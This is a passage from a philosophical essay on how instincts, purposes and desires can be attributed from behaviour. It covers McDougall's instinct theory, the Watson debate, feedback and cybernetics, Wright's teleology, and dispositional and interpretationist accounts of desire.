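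Kuo argued that the behaviour attributed to instincts varies greatly. Even nest-building varies, he reasoned, so it cannot come from a definite inherited pattern of nerves, and therefore there is no nest-building instinct. McDougall thought this argument was valid but had a false premise. He no longer believed that an instinct was a fixed pattern of movement, so he did not see the variation as evidence against instincts.

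Kuo later did the sort of experiment that the dispute had lacked. In a study that he published in 1930, he raised kittens in three ways and tested whether they killed rats:

| How Kuo raised the kittens | Kittens | Killed a rat |
|---|---|---|
| With a mother that killed rats in front of them | 21 | 18 |
| Alone | 20 | 9 |
| With a rat as a companion | 18 | 3 |

According to Qian and colleagues, he concluded that an experimenter can make a kitten kill, love, hate, fear or play with a rat.

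Upbringing made a very large difference. But nine of the kittens that grew up alone killed rats without ever having seen it done, which is hard to explain if kittens learn to kill only by example. Herrnstein asks whether calling a cat's pounce "predatory" attributes something to the cat that we wouldn't attribute to a chicken, even if the chicken moved in the same way, and the nine kittens suggest that it does.

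McDougall's theory could accommodate all three results, since he had always said that experience modifies instincts. But it could also have accommodated the opposite results. If none of the solitary kittens had killed a rat, he could have said that the instinct had not matured yet. If the kittens that had lived with rats had killed as often as the others, he could have said that the instinct was too strong for experience to suppress.

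McDougall had a better argument for heredity in general, which he used against the psychologist C. C. Josey. A stag grows antlers and fights, and a doe does neither. He thought it as absurd to say that surroundings alone make the stag fight as to say that they alone make its antlers grow. This seems right, and it shows that animals inherit something that affects how they behave, but it doesn't show that what they inherit divides into the instincts on McDougall's list.

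Whether instincts are innate is a separate question from whether they explain anything. Dunlap's objection would apply just as well to a learned "habit of pugnacity". Herrnstein quotes the psychologist Karl Lashley, who complained in 1938 that psychologists had blamed heredity when the real objection to instincts was that they were imaginary forces. Psychologists then went on explaining behaviour by drives, needs and desires, which were open to the same objection.

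### What brittleness adds to breaking

If the circularity charge works against instincts, it should also work against brittleness. We learn that a kind of glass is brittle by seeing pieces of it break, and then we say that a pane broke because it was brittle. Philosophers disagree about what that explanation amounts to.

Gilbert Ryle, in *The Concept of Mind* (1949), held that calling a glass brittle means only that it would break if someone struck it, dropped it, and so on, and does not report any hidden state of the glass. Ryle called such statements "inference-tickets", because they entitle us to go from "a stone hit the glass" to "the glass broke". The stone caused the break, not the brittleness, but mentioning the brittleness tells us that the glass would break whenever something hit it. Similarly, if a man passes the salt because he is polite, his politeness is just that he passes things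 when other people want them, not an inner event that came before the passing.

On Ryle's view, a disposition helps explain an act by connecting it with many other possible acts. The rat's maternal instinct would connect the dragging with what she would do if someone moved the nest or if the young one squealed. But the instinct could not be the cause of these acts.

David Armstrong, in *A Materialist Theory of the Mind* (1968), thought that a disposition could explain the behaviour it is inferred from. He argued that brittleness is a physical state of the glass, presumably the way its molecules hold together, which we identify by what it does. Suppose that two glasses, one ordinary and one toughened, stand in a cupboard and nobody ever strikes either of them. It is still true that the ordinary one would have broken if struck and the toughened one would not. Since neither has been struck or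 broken, this difference must lie in what the glasses are like now.

This is persuasive, and Ryle says little about why his conditionals are true. Some philosophers believe that the most basic properties in physics, such as electric charge, may be dispositions with no further property underlying them. Even if that is so, it is no reason to think the same of a hen's dispositions.

Armstrong's view also explains what was wrong with the answer about opium. The candidate was right that opium has a dormitive virtue, because something in it does put people to sleep. He would have been wrong if patients had slept equally well after a sugar pill. But he could not say what in the opium put them to sleep, and the joke is that he took the name "dormitive virtue" for a description of how it worked. A German pharmacist isolated morphine from opium in the early nineteenth century, and in the 1970s researchers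 found the brain receptors that morphine acts on.

However, Armstrong's view does not imply that each disposition has one basis. Glass, biscuits and dry leaves are all brittle, but their internal structures have little in common. A cat's disposition to hunt could depend on one structure in its brain or on twenty. If it depends on twenty that also do other jobs, Armstrong can agree that the cat has the disposition, and Dunlap can still call "the hunting instinct" a heading for classifying behaviour.

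### When the explanation is not circular

A claim about a disposition needs to predict something beyond the behaviour that suggested it. According to *Killing behaviors in rodents* (2026), the French neurobiologist Pierre Karli arrived at Curt Richter's laboratory in Baltimore in 1954 and had too few cages, so he housed his rats and mice together. Some of the rats killed the mice and others did not. Richter urged him to find out whether the killing was a "stable all-or-nothing response". If it is stable, then we can call a rat a mouse-killer after one death and predict that it will probably kill the next mouse too. If each rat kills one day and not the next, with no pattern, the label only describes what the rat has already done.

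Prediction of this kind is enough for Ryle. Anyone who agrees with Armstrong that the disposition is a state that *causes* the behaviour also needs evidence of that state besides the behaviour itself. This might be evidence of a hormone whose level rises before the behaviour begins, or of a part of the brain whose removal abolishes it. McDougall hoped that the study of heredity would supply such evidence, since he thought it highly probable that instincts were inherited as distinct units, as Gregor Mendel had found for the traits of peas. It was sensible to look for this evidence, but McDougall was a long way from finding it.

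Psychologists also need a rule for counting dispositions, or they can add a new one whenever an old one fails. McDougall's official rule was to count emotions, but it is hard to identify the emotions of a wasp. He used a better rule in arguing against the sociologist Franklin Giddings, who had tried to explain herding without a herd instinct. Giddings suggested that everything unfamiliar alarms animals and that they are calm only among their own kind. McDougall replied that the most timid animals should then be the most gregarious. Yet hares are timid and solitary, while peccaries fear almost nothing and live in herds. Some birds flock only in certain seasons, when they seem no more timid than during the rest of the year.

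These are a naturalist's impressions rather than measurements, but the reasoning is good. It treats two dispositions as distinct if one can change while the other stays the same, which doesn't require knowing what a peccary feels. We could apply the same rule to Dewey's fears. If treatment cures someone's fear of the dentist but leaves her as frightened of ghosts as ever, she had at least two dispositions. If a sedative calms both fears, they probably have something in common as well.

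## Recognising a goal from the outside

Once McDougall accepted that several instincts can produce the same movements, he identified an instinct mainly by its goal. But a bird cannot tell anyone its goal, so an observer has to work it out by watching.

His method was to see what ends the activity. Someone who watches one bird pick up one twig may not know what it is doing. If he watches many birds of that species, he will see that they keep returning to the work until they have built a nest of a certain form and then start on something else, so the nest is the goal. Watching one bird for one afternoon would not be enough, since it might stop when it gets dark and resume the next morning.

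Inferring a goal from behaviour is less circular than it sounds, because the inference can be wrong. Beckner (1967), in *Teleology*, points out that we can guess a goal from an animal's persistence and then check the guess by seeing whether the animal adjusts to changed conditions. If we had guessed that a nesting bird just liked collecting twigs, we would have to revise the guess when it finished the nest and ignored the remaining twigs.

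### Seven marks of purpose

McDougall also wanted to know how striving towards a goal differs from every other kind of movement. He listed seven outward marks:

1. The creature can start moving on its own initiative.
2. It persists, whether it started by itself or something outside set it off.
3. It varies its movements, or their direction, while it persists.
4. It stops when it has brought about a particular kind of change in its situation, and not before.
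5. Its movements seem to prepare for the new situation they are about to bring about.
6. When the same situation comes round again, it does much the same thing, but usually a little better.
7. Its whole body takes part as far as necessary, and its other activities give way.

He was not sure that the last mark applied to every case, but he thought the third was especially important. When a hungry dog finds food shut in a cage, it first tries to squeeze through a gap. Then it prowls round looking for other gaps, bites and claws at the bars, and turns the cage over. A reflex such as a knee jerk, by contrast, is much the same every time unless something interferes with it.

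McDougall claimed that undoubted reflexes show none of these marks and that every instinctive action people have observed in detail shows them all. His claim about reflexes is too strong. Coughing is a reflex, but a person with a crumb in the windpipe coughs until the crumb is out and then stops, which looks like the second and fourth marks. Variation is harder to find in a reflex, so McDougall was probably right to give it the most weight.

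### The debate with Watson

He also thought that nothing in the inorganic world shows these marks, and that the urge towards a goal is unlike anything known in inanimate nature. He therefore called himself a vitalist, "provisionally at least". By *vitalism* he meant any view on which the physical sciences, as they then stood, cannot fully explain life and mind. This is milder than believing in a special life force, and he left it to metaphysics to decide whether the gap was permanent.

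One of McDougall's examples came from a drive alongside a flock of geese flying south. Two birds fell behind the flock by what he judged to be at least two miles. After about ten minutes they began to close the gap, and soon rejoined the flock. A mechanist could say that the sight of the flock acted on their flight muscles and turned them towards it. McDougall replied that the birds also had to speed up, because they had fallen behind. He thought they felt uneasy alone, recognised the flock and strove to reach it.

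John B. Watson, the founder of behaviourism, wanted psychologists to study only the observable behaviour of people and animals. He debated McDougall in Washington on 5 February 1924, and *The Battle of Behaviorism* (Watson and McDougall, 1929) contains both sides of the debate. In *Behaviorism*, Watson (1929) wrote that he found no scientific evidence for a vitalistic principle such as McDougall's "purpose", and that "the ordinary laws of physics and chemistry" were enough to explain behaviour.

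Watson's alternative was conditioning. He reported that a loud noise frightens nearly every infant. If an experimenter strikes a steel bar behind a child's head once or twice while showing him a harmless object, the child becomes afraid of the object. Watson thought that more complicated behaviour was built up in a similar way. For example, a man stands up, bows and offers a chair when his wife enters the room. Each response once had its own stimulus, but all three have accompanied her entrance so often that the sight of her now sets them off.

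This may explain why the man stands up, but it is less good at explaining what he does if the chair is broken. He will probably fetch another from the next room, or give her his own, and he may never have done either before. Watson could suppose a further conditioned response for each obstacle, and he believed that conditioning could produce many millions of responses. But he would have to add them after seeing what the man did, which is what critics of instinct complained about in McDougall.

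McDougall's own arguments in the debate were uneven. In *Fundamentals of Psychology*, McDougall (1929) reasonably objected that a judge could not try a murder case without asking about the accused's intentions, and that Watson's psychology had no place for intentions. But he also argued that if all human action is mechanically determined, nobody should bother trying to prevent a war, because it will or won't happen whatever anyone does. That does not follow. If people's plans help determine whether there is a war, those plans matter a great deal, even if earlier causes determined them.

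The psychologist Robert Woodworth made a similar point when he wrote that "a purpose is certainly a cause". McDougall quoted him in a chapter for Murchison's *Psychologies of 1930* (1930) and accused him of confusion. But in the same chapter McDougall defined a mechanistic explanation as one that leaves out any reference to a goal or the future. By this definition no purposive process could be mechanistic, whatever engineers built, so the disagreement was partly about the meaning of "mechanistic".

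The audience in Washington voted against Watson by a small majority. McDougall (1929) added in his *Postscript* that the women students had voted almost unanimously for Watson. He discounted their votes and called the result "an overwhelming verdict of sober good sense".

### Purpose as something a rat can show

The American philosopher Ralph Barton Perry and psychologist Edward Tolman agreed with McDougall about purpose and with Watson about vitalism. They tried to define purpose as a feature of behaviour that anyone could observe.

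An event happens *for the sake of* a result only if the fact that it leads to that result helps explain why it happens. A stone sliding over ice tends to come to rest, and cooling water tends to freeze, but Perry (1917) argued in *Purpose as Tendency and Adaptation* that we single out such end states because they are striking, and that they play no special part in producing the steps that lead to them. The stone does not slow down for the sake of stopping, any more than for the sake of reaching half its original speed.

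He then distinguished tending towards a balance from tending to *maintain* one. He expressed the second as

O₁ + Eₐ − Oᵣ = O₁

where O₁ is the organism's normal state, Eₐ is the effect of something in its surroundings and Oᵣ is the organism's response. For example, if sunshine adds three degrees to a room at twenty and an air conditioner takes three away, the room is back at twenty. An ordinary clock merely runs down. A clock with an extra mechanism that rewound the spring whenever it grew slack would be more like an organism.

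Perry's examples of maintaining a balance include coughing and breathing faster when there is too much carbon dioxide in the blood, but few people would call these purposive. In later papers he looked to learning for what distinguishes purposive behaviour. Tolman developed this idea in *Purposive Behavior in Animals and Men* (1932), calling behaviour purposive if it shows *docility*, a readiness to try different ways of reaching an end and to settle on the better ones. If a rat has been taking the long way through a maze to food and an experimenter opens a short cut, the rat will usually explore the short cut and come to prefer it. A ball rolling down a sloping maze keeps taking the same sort of path, even after a thousand runs.

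Tolman called himself a behaviourist and made no use of introspection, which McDougall considered perverse. But Tolman agreed with McDougall that an instinct should be defined by its end, and McDougall was happy to quote him.

Beckner objects that docility cannot be part of what purpose *is*, because anything an animal learns could in principle be innate. This seems right, since a rat born knowing the best route through every maze would have no routes left to learn but would still be going for the food. Docility is better thought of as evidence of purpose. When a rat drops the long route for the short one, it is hard to believe that it was only repeating a series of turns.

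### Feedback

During the Second World War, engineers built machines that seemed to pursue things. According to Pickering's *The Birth of Cybernetics*, Norbert Wiener and Julian Bigelow worked on a device to predict where an enemy aircraft would be by the time a shell could reach it. Their paper with the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth grew out of that work.

Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943), in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, proposed to classify behaviour by an object's inputs and outputs, ignoring how the object is made. They called behaviour *active* if the object supplies the energy for it, and *passive* if it does not, as when someone throws a stone. Active behaviour is purposeful, on their definition, if we can interpret it as directed to a final condition in which the object reaches "a definite correlation in time or in space" with something else.

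"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" does not attribute a purpose in this sense to every machine. A roulette wheel is designed to have none. A clock serves its owner's purposes, but its movement is not directed to any final condition. A gun has no purpose of its own either, since anyone can fire it at random. A target-seeking torpedo does have one, because reaching the target is part of how it works.

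It does this by negative feedback, acting to shrink its remaining error. Suppose the torpedo is pointing *e* degrees to one side of its target, and at each correction it turns back by *k* times *e*. Its next error will be

(1 − k) × e

If k is 0.5, an error of 8 degrees shrinks to 4, then 2, then 1. If k is 2.5, the error becomes −12, then 18, then −27, so the torpedo swings further to each side and misses. Rosenblueth and colleagues noticed a similar pattern in patients with damage to the cerebellum, a part of the brain that helps control movement. When such a patient lifts a glass of water to his mouth, his hand swings more and more widely until the water spills. They suggested that the cerebellum's main job is to control feedback in purposeful movement. Their account is more plausible because it explains this particular way in which purposive action goes wrong.

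"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" says that all purposeful behaviour requires feedback, but it also describes purposeful behaviour without feedback, such as a snake's strike at a frog, which is too fast for the snake to correct. Presumably the snake needs a signal from the frog before the strike but not during it.

The feedback account can also explain the behaviour of McDougall's geese fairly easily. A machine can set its speed by its distance from the flock, just as it can set its course by the flock's direction. Closing the gap is therefore no evidence of anything beyond physics, although the geese may still have felt something.

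### A thermostat, a missile and a marble

McDougall said that nothing inorganic shows his seven marks. Here is roughly how three inanimate things do:

| Mark | Thermostat with its heating | Homing missile | Marble in a bowl |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starts by itself | Partly: it has its own power but waits for the room to cool | Partly: it carries fuel but someone has to launch it | No |
| Persists | Yes | Yes | Yes, until it settles |
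| Varies its movements | No: it only switches on and off | Yes, in direction | No: it follows the slope |
| Stops at the goal and not before | Yes | Usually, though it can run out of fuel | Yes, if the bowl is smooth |
| Prepares for what comes next | No | Some do, by aiming ahead of the target | No |
| Improves with practice | No | No | No |
| Acts as a whole | Yes, but it has nothing else to do | Yes, for much the same reason | Yes, trivially |

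The scores are debatable, and later writers have proposed numerical measures of goal-directedness instead. But even the marble has three of the marks, so persisting, stopping in the right place and acting as a whole are weak evidence of a goal by themselves. The only mark the missile clearly lacks is improvement with practice, and engineers have since built machines that learn.

The engineers built the missile using only mechanical processes, which McDougall had argued could not produce this sort of behaviour. He could reply that the missile's purpose belongs to the people who built it, who certainly had one, but this would not save his claim about the behaviour.

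The missile and the marble both end up in the same place from many starting points, so we need another way to tell them apart. Rosenblueth and colleagues would call the marble passive, because whoever pushes it up the side of the bowl supplies the energy that brings it back. But they also class a bird's soaring flight as passive, because the bird uses energy from the air, and a vulture soaring towards a carcass surely has the carcass as its goal. They could answer that the vulture steers with its own muscles, but then the steering matters rather than the source of most of the energy.

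The biologist George Sommerhoff had a better answer, which Beckner explains in reply to a similar puzzle about rivers. A river flows persistently to the sea and goes round obstacles, but nobody thinks the sea is its goal. For Sommerhoff, purposive behaviour requires two things that *could* have varied independently, such as the position of an aircraft and the direction a tracking device points. The device has a goal if the aircraft's earlier position helps determine where the device points now, so that it ends up pointing at the aircraft.

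An engineer could rewire the device to point away from every aircraft, but no similar change could be made to a marble or a river, because the slope of the ground already fixes which way they go.

### The goose and the wasp

Animals do not always show the marks of a goal either. In 1938 the zoologists Konrad Lorenz and Niko Tinbergen described how a greylag goose retrieves an egg that has rolled out of her nest. She stretches out her neck, hooks her bill over the egg and draws it towards her, moving her bill from side to side to keep the egg from slipping away. If someone removes the egg after she has started, she usually goes on drawing her bill back to the nest with nothing under it, but the side-to-side movements stop.

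The goose therefore needs feedback from the egg to steer, but not to continue a pull once she has begun it. The pull fails McDougall's fourth mark because it continues even when there is nothing to retrieve. This doesn't show that she lacks the goal of getting the egg back, because if the egg has only rolled to one side, seeing it outside the nest can prompt her to pull again. She adjusts between pulls, so an observer who watched only one would underestimate how flexible her behaviour is.

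The other famous case is a digger wasp of the genus *Sphex*. She brings a paralysed cricket to her burrow, leaves it at the entrance, goes inside to look, and then drags it in. If an experimenter moves the cricket a few inches while she is inside, she brings it back to the entrance and goes in to look again. In the version that philosophers usually tell, one wasp did this forty times without ever pulling the cricket straight in. Douglas Hofstadter coined the word "sphexish" for behaviour that seems intelligent but is mechanical, and Daniel Dennett used the story for thirty years.

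Keijzer (2013), in *The Sphex story*, traced the story back to an experiment that the French naturalist Henri Fabre published in 1879. Fabre did repeat the experiment forty times with one wasp, but when he tried it on another colony of the same species, the first wasp dragged the cricket straight in after two or three attempts, and her neighbours soon did the same. In America, George and Elizabeth Peckham tested a wasp on several days. She went back inside alone four times on the first day and seven times on the last before she dragged the prey straight in. The popular version comes from a 1963 book by an engineer, Dean Wooldridge. Keijzer found that one of Wooldridge's likely sources reported the Peckhams' result in the same paragraph as Fabre's, but Wooldridge left it out.

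Later biologists also got mixed results. Jane Brockmann tested 31 wasps, moving the prey to up to fifteen different places. Twelve wasps went back into the burrow every time, ten broke the pattern by dragging the prey in, five gave up looking for it, and the other four did not finish. Brockmann thought the repetition was probably useful, because prey can get stuck if a wasp pulls it in the wrong way. Another biologist, Walter Teschner, pointed out that some wasps need to go into the burrow to turn round.

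Teschner also watched a wasp that had dug her burrow on a steep slope, so her caterpillar kept sliding away when she let go of it to turn. She lost it six times. On the seventh try she gripped it by the middle, hauled it above the hole and held it with her legs while she turned. This naturally occurring case is a good example of McDougall's third mark.

The cricket test does not show that digger wasps are automata. Someone who watched only Fabre's forty trials would think the wasp incapable of adjusting, while someone who saw her only on Teschner's slope would think her quite resourceful. It also matters which goal we are testing for. The biologist Gerard Baerends found sand-wasps rigid about getting a caterpillar into the nest, and could make them repeat the visit up to twenty times. But they were flexible about how many caterpillars they supplied. When he gave the same species plaster nests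 and changed the number of caterpillars inside, the wasps adjusted how many more they brought.

### Missing goals and too many goals

The philosopher Richard Taylor (1950), in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, criticised the 1943 paper for defining behaviour so broadly that even a motionless object "behaves" if the things around it are moving. He, and later Israel Scheffler, also raised the more serious difficulty that people and animals often pursue things that are not there.

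Suppose a man gropes in a drawer for matches that he used up yesterday. He clearly has a goal, but he cannot reach a "definite correlation" with the matches, because there are none. Signals from the matches cannot be correcting his movements either. Scheffler gives a similar example of a cat crouching in front of an empty mousehole.

One reply is to consider what would happen if the goal existed. If there were matches in the drawer, the man would take them out and stop groping. If a mouse appeared, the cat would pounce. This reply handles both examples, but not every missing goal. For centuries people tried to construct a square with the same area as a given circle, using only a ruler and compasses, and in 1882 Ferdinand von Lindemann proved that this is impossible. Those people would not have succeeded in any possible situation, yet they were certainly trying to square the circle.

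Another reply puts the goal inside the agent. McDougall wrote in his 1930 chapter that we are moved by our present foresight of a future event, not by the event itself. Taylor thought that purposive behaviour requires a desire and a belief, though he used both words broadly. In his sense, a man whose chair collapses believed that it would hold him, even if he had never thought about it. Either view explains the man at the drawer, who thinks there are matches in it. Both are harder to apply to a wasp, because we would first have to find out whether she foresees or believes anything.

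Scheffler's other objection is that one piece of behaviour can fit several goals. When a missile hits an aircraft, it reaches a definite position relative to the aircraft, the pilot, the hottest engine and the patch of sea underneath. By the 1943 definition, any of these could be its goal.

We can rule out some possible goals by varying the situation. If the pilot drops a burning flare and the missile follows the flare, it was seeking heat. If he ejects and the missile doesn't follow him, it wasn't seeking the pilot. But some results always occur together. Whenever a cat catches a mouse, there is one fewer mouse at large, so no experiment can separate the two results. We would still say that the cat was trying to catch the mouse, not to reduce the number of mice at large.

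### Wright's "because"

The American philosopher Larry Wright offered an analysis that helps with both problems. In *Teleological Explanations* (1976) he held that a creature does something, B, for the sake of a goal, G, when two conditions are met:

1. B tends to bring about G.
2. B occurs *because* it tends to bring about G.

The second condition is very close to what Perry said about "for the sake of" in 1917. The cat crouches at a mousehole because crouching there tends to catch mice. This tendency is a fact about the present, so the condition does not require the future to act on the past. The tendency also exists even if this particular hole is empty, so catching a mouse can be the cat's goal when there is no mouse.

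The same condition rules out some of the surplus goals. Crouching also tends to make the cat's legs stiff, but that isn't why the cat crouches. If crouching no longer helped the cat catch mice but still made its legs stiff, the cat would presumably soon stop crouching.

Wright's analysis also correctly implies that the marble does not have the goal of reaching the bottom of the bowl. Suppose the marble is sitting in a dent halfway up the side. A dog in its position would make the short climb over the edge of the dent to get to the bottom, but the marble stays where it is, because whether a movement leads to the bottom has no effect on whether the marble moves that way.

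In *Teleology*, Tugby (2024) argues against attempts to reduce goal-directedness to something else, and grounds many cases of it in the powers things have. If he is right, we might still recognise a goal by McDougall's marks, but having a goal would not consist in showing them.

Wright's "because" is also ambiguous. If it can refer to natural selection, even the spider-hunting wasp that sealed an empty cell was acting for the sake of feeding her young. Every naturally selected function would then be a goal, and high reward would likewise be the goal of every network trained by reward.

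A stricter reading requires that the individual wasp would change her behaviour if it no longer tended to feed her young. The spider-hunter fails that test, because she went on just the same for two days while someone kept emptying her cell.

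## Desire as a disposition to act

Someone who wants a cup of tea will usually try to get one, but how she tries depends on what she believes. She will go to the kitchen if she thinks there is tea there, and to the shop if she thinks there isn't. So if wanting tea is just a disposition to act, as many philosophers hold, it has to be a disposition to do whatever would get her some tea if she were right about where the tea is, rather than a disposition to go to the kitchen.

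The American philosopher Robert Stalnaker turned this idea into a pair of definitions in *Inquiry* (1984), which Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini quote. In slightly simpler words:

- A person desires P if, and only if, she is disposed to do things that would tend to bring P about if all her beliefs were true.
- A person believes P if, and only if, she is disposed to do things that would tend to satisfy her desires if P and all her other beliefs were true.

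The first definition mentions beliefs because people sometimes act on false ones. Suppose a man stirs salt into his tea, thinking it is sugar. His action tends to produce salty tea, which he doesn't want. If his belief were true, he would get sweet tea, so he desires sweet tea. The definition also covers a man searching a drawer for matches he has already used up.

The dispositional theory of desire has trouble with people who tried to square the circle, because their belief that it was possible could not be true. On the usual theory of conditionals, which Stalnaker helped to develop, every conditional with an impossible "if" clause is automatically true. Anyone who believed something impossible would then count as desiring everything. In a chapter of Lauria and Deonna's *The Nature of Desire* (2017), Sabine Döring and Bahadir Eker take the view that some of these conditionals are false,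 which would avoid this result.

The tennis player whose nerves make her double fault also seems to fit the definition of desiring to double fault. But she is disposed to serve in only one way. A player who really wanted a double fault would also be willing to hit the ball into the net or over the fence.

### One umbrella, several explanations

Stalnaker defines belief and desire in terms of each other, so we cannot first find out what someone desires and then what she believes. This is a bit like knowing only that *x* + *y* = 10. We can't work out *x* without knowing *y*, but a second equation may let us work out both.

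Suppose Anna takes an umbrella when she leaves for work. The obvious explanation is that she wants to stay dry and believes it will rain. But perhaps a colleague lent her the umbrella and she wants to return it, or perhaps she thinks it makes her look respectable. She might even want to get wet, and believe that umbrellas draw the rain onto whoever is holding them. Taking the umbrella makes sense on any of these explanations, so we have to ask what she would do in other situations:

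| What Anna wants | What she believes | She hears that it will stay dry | Her colleague phones in sick | She sees someone staying dry under an umbrella |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To stay dry | It will rain, and umbrellas keep rain off | Leaves it | Takes it | Takes it |
| To return the umbrella | Her colleague will be at work | Takes it | Leaves it | Takes it |
| To look respectable | Respectable people carry umbrellas | Takes it | Takes it | Takes it |
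| To get wet | It will rain, and umbrellas draw rain | Leaves it | Takes it | Leaves it |

Each test relies on assumptions. We can use the new forecast to learn about Anna's desires only if she hears it, believes it, and doesn't change her mind about what she wants.

The strange explanation in the last row makes the same predictions as the obvious one until Anna sees somebody staying dry under an umbrella. Even then, someone determined to keep it could say that she thinks that umbrella was faulty. Critics complained that McDougall could defend his claims about instincts in much the same way. But if Anna does think that, she should leave her own umbrella at home when she learns that it is the same faulty model. Adding beliefs therefore gets harder as we learn more about what she would do, although more than one explanation may still fit.

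### Direction of fit

Stalnaker gives belief and desire matching roles, so it would help to have another way to tell them apart. The British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe imagined a man shopping with a list while a detective writes down what he buys. If the shopping doesn't match the list, the man has made a mistake in his shopping, but if it doesn't match the detective's record, the mistake is in the record. Desires are like the list and beliefs are like the record, so philosophers say that they have different *directions of fit*.

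Michael Smith defended a dispositional account of desire in *The Humean Theory of Motivation* (1987) and later tried to explain direction of fit without a metaphor. Sobel and Copp (2001) quote his explanation, from *The Moral Problem* (1994), in *Against direction of fit accounts of belief and desire*. When someone has a perception with the content that not-P, a belief that P tends to disappear, while a desire that P tends to persist and disposes her to bring P about. For example, a woman who believes that the window is shut will stop believing it when she sees that it is open. If she wants the window shut, she will still want that and will probably close it.

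Sobel and Copp object that a person can keep a belief despite a perception that contradicts it. An experienced driver who sees what looks like a puddle on a hot, dry road still believes that the road is dry. Smith could reply that a perception removes a contrary belief only when the person accepts the perception as accurate. But accepting it as accurate is a belief, so he would be using belief to explain what belief is. Sobel and Copp also describe a fair-weather fan, Sue, who wants the 49ers to win but stops wanting it when she sees that they are losing. Her desire changes in response to the facts, as a belief would.

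The circularity would be serious if Smith had to define belief on its own. It matters less if he defines belief, desire and perception together, by how they affect each other and behaviour, as Stalnaker does with belief and desire. Sue is an exception, but Smith was only describing what desires tend to do. Most people still want to be warm when they notice they are cold.

Smith needs some distinction of this sort. Richard Holton points out in lecture notes on MIT OpenCourseWare that if anything that gets us to act counts as a desire, then of course we have a desire whenever we act.

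### What an interpreter adds

Interpretationists explain desire in terms of how an observer makes sense of behaviour. Someone playing against a chess program usually knows nothing about its code, but she assumes that it wants to win and knows where the pieces are, so she expects it to make a good move. Daniel Dennett called this taking the *intentional stance*. He held that any system whose behaviour we can predict well in this way is "in the fullest sense of the word a believer". He also required that treating the system as having beliefs and desires should explain its behaviour better than treating it as a physical object or an artefact. A thermostat doesn't clearly meet this requirement, because saying that it wants the room to be warm adds little to a description of its switch.

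Donald Davidson held that we have to work out what a speaker means and what he believes together. Suppose a stranger looks out of the window, says a word nobody else in the room understands, and picks up an umbrella. If the word means "rain", he probably believes that it is raining. If it means "sunshine", he may want the umbrella for shade. Davidson thought that we can interpret the stranger only by assuming that he is mostly consistent and mostly right about his surroundings. Davidson also held that what a fully informed interpreter could learn about someone's beliefs is "all there is to learn". Unlike Dennett, he argued that a creature without a language, such as a terrier, cannot have beliefs.

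Interpretationists and dispositionalists agree that having a desire does not require any particular inner structure. Lederman and Mahowald explain in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* that an interpretationist does not need to find, say, a particular neuron for each belief, or require the system to be conscious or intelligent. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini similarly conclude from Stalnaker's theory that even a simple program trained by reward could have beliefs if it responded to changes in its environment in ways that promoted its goals.

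Stalnaker's account and interpretationism differ in how much rationality they require. Stalnaker requires some, since he assumes that people tend to do what would satisfy their desires if their beliefs were true. But his definitions do not require those beliefs to be sensible. Suppose everything Anna is disposed to do fits with her wanting to get wet and believing that umbrellas attract rain. Stalnaker would need some further reason to reject that explanation. An interpretationist can already reject it, because Anna has lived among umbrellas for years and a reasonable person with her experience would not believe that they attract rain.

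This advice helps us understand Anna, but it can mislead when people really are unreasonable. A man with a phobia may know that a lift is safe and still take the stairs. An interpreter trying to make him look as rational as possible would say he believes the lift is dangerous. Yet he says it is safe when asked, and he lets his children ride in it without worrying. Dennett and Davidson both allowed for some irrationality in people who are mostly rational, but it still seems odd that what the man believes should depend on how reasonable the belief would make him look.

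### The man who turns on radios

The philosopher Warren Quinn imagined being in a state that disposes him to turn on any radio he sees is off, though he does not want to hear music, news or anything else. Quinn thought that this disposition would not make his behaviour intelligible, and that a desire can make behaviour intelligible only if it involves seeing something good in its object. If he is right, being disposed to act is not enough for having a desire.

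Graham Oddie develops the example in another chapter of Lauria and Deonna's collection. A demon has put a chip in Radioman's brain that makes him turn on every radio within reach. He dislikes the noise and dislikes turning the radios on, but he cannot stop himself. Radiowoman has the same disposition, but the thought of a playing radio attracts her, and she feels satisfied when she hears one come on. Because Radiowoman wants the radios on and Radioman doesn't, Oddie concludes that desire must be more than a disposition to behave in a certain way.

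But Radioman and Radiowoman are not disposed to do all the same things. If a surgeon offered to remove the tendency, Radioman would accept at once, while Radiowoman would probably refuse because she would miss the radios.

Döring and Eker reply along similar lines. They think that someone with a genuine desire is also disposed to make plans for satisfying it, whereas someone with a compulsion plans to avoid acting on it. A woman who wanted radios on might set off early in order to walk past the electrical shop, while a man with a compulsion to turn them on might take a longer route to avoid it. If Quinn's Radioman makes plans like the woman's, they are willing to say that he has a desire, though a bizarre one. They also doubt that it would help if he saw something good in turning on radios, since we would find him even more puzzling if he believed that it was good in itself.

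This seems a good reply for adult humans, and an interpretationist could use it too, since "he wants the radios on" wrongly predicts that he will refuse the operation. It works less well for animals. A terrier probably makes no long-term plans, and nobody can ask it whether it would like to stop chasing rabbits. A dispositionalist who thinks terriers have desires needs a simpler way to tell a desire from a compulsion. They could check whether the animal adjusts when its usual method fails, but a compulsive person can also be very resourceful about finding another radio.

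### The Weather Watchers

A desire without any disposition to act is harder to find. The philosopher Timothy Schroeder suggested the example of wanting a committee to decide in your favour without your doing anything to bring that about. But as Döring and Eker point out, if you wanted that, you would stop a well-connected uncle from telephoning the committee on your behalf.

Galen Strawson's example, in *Mental Reality* (1994), is more difficult. His Weather Watchers are intelligent creatures rooted to the surface of their planet. They are deeply interested in the weather, but they cannot move, make a sound, or even deliberately imagine anything. Strawson thought they could still want the sun to come out. If he is right, a disposition to act is not *necessary* for desire.

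Döring and Eker reply that the Weather Watchers can have dispositions that never manifest. They imagine one called Wendy, who strongly favours snow and is averse to rain. If she could imagine things at will, and thought that imagining a type of weather would help to bring it about, she would imagine snow and not rain. They think this is true of Wendy now, even though she can never do either.

Milligan (2007), in *Whimsical Desires*, sides with Strawson and argues that the conditions that trigger a disposition cannot include turning something into an agent. He is disposed to applaud at the end of *Tristan und Isolde*, but a pile of the chemicals in his body is not, even though it would applaud if someone arranged it into a copy of him. A paralysed person is different, because she is already an agent and may be frustrated because she is disposed to do things she cannot do.

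Wendy differs from the pile of chemicals because something about her already favours snow over rain, while nothing about the chemicals favours applauding over booing. But that something seems to be her desire for snow. If we have to mention that desire to explain why she would imagine snow, the disposition looks like a result of the desire rather than the desire itself. Someone who agrees with Armstrong that a disposition is an inner state could identify that state with the desire, but it would be a state that had never produced any behaviour and never could.

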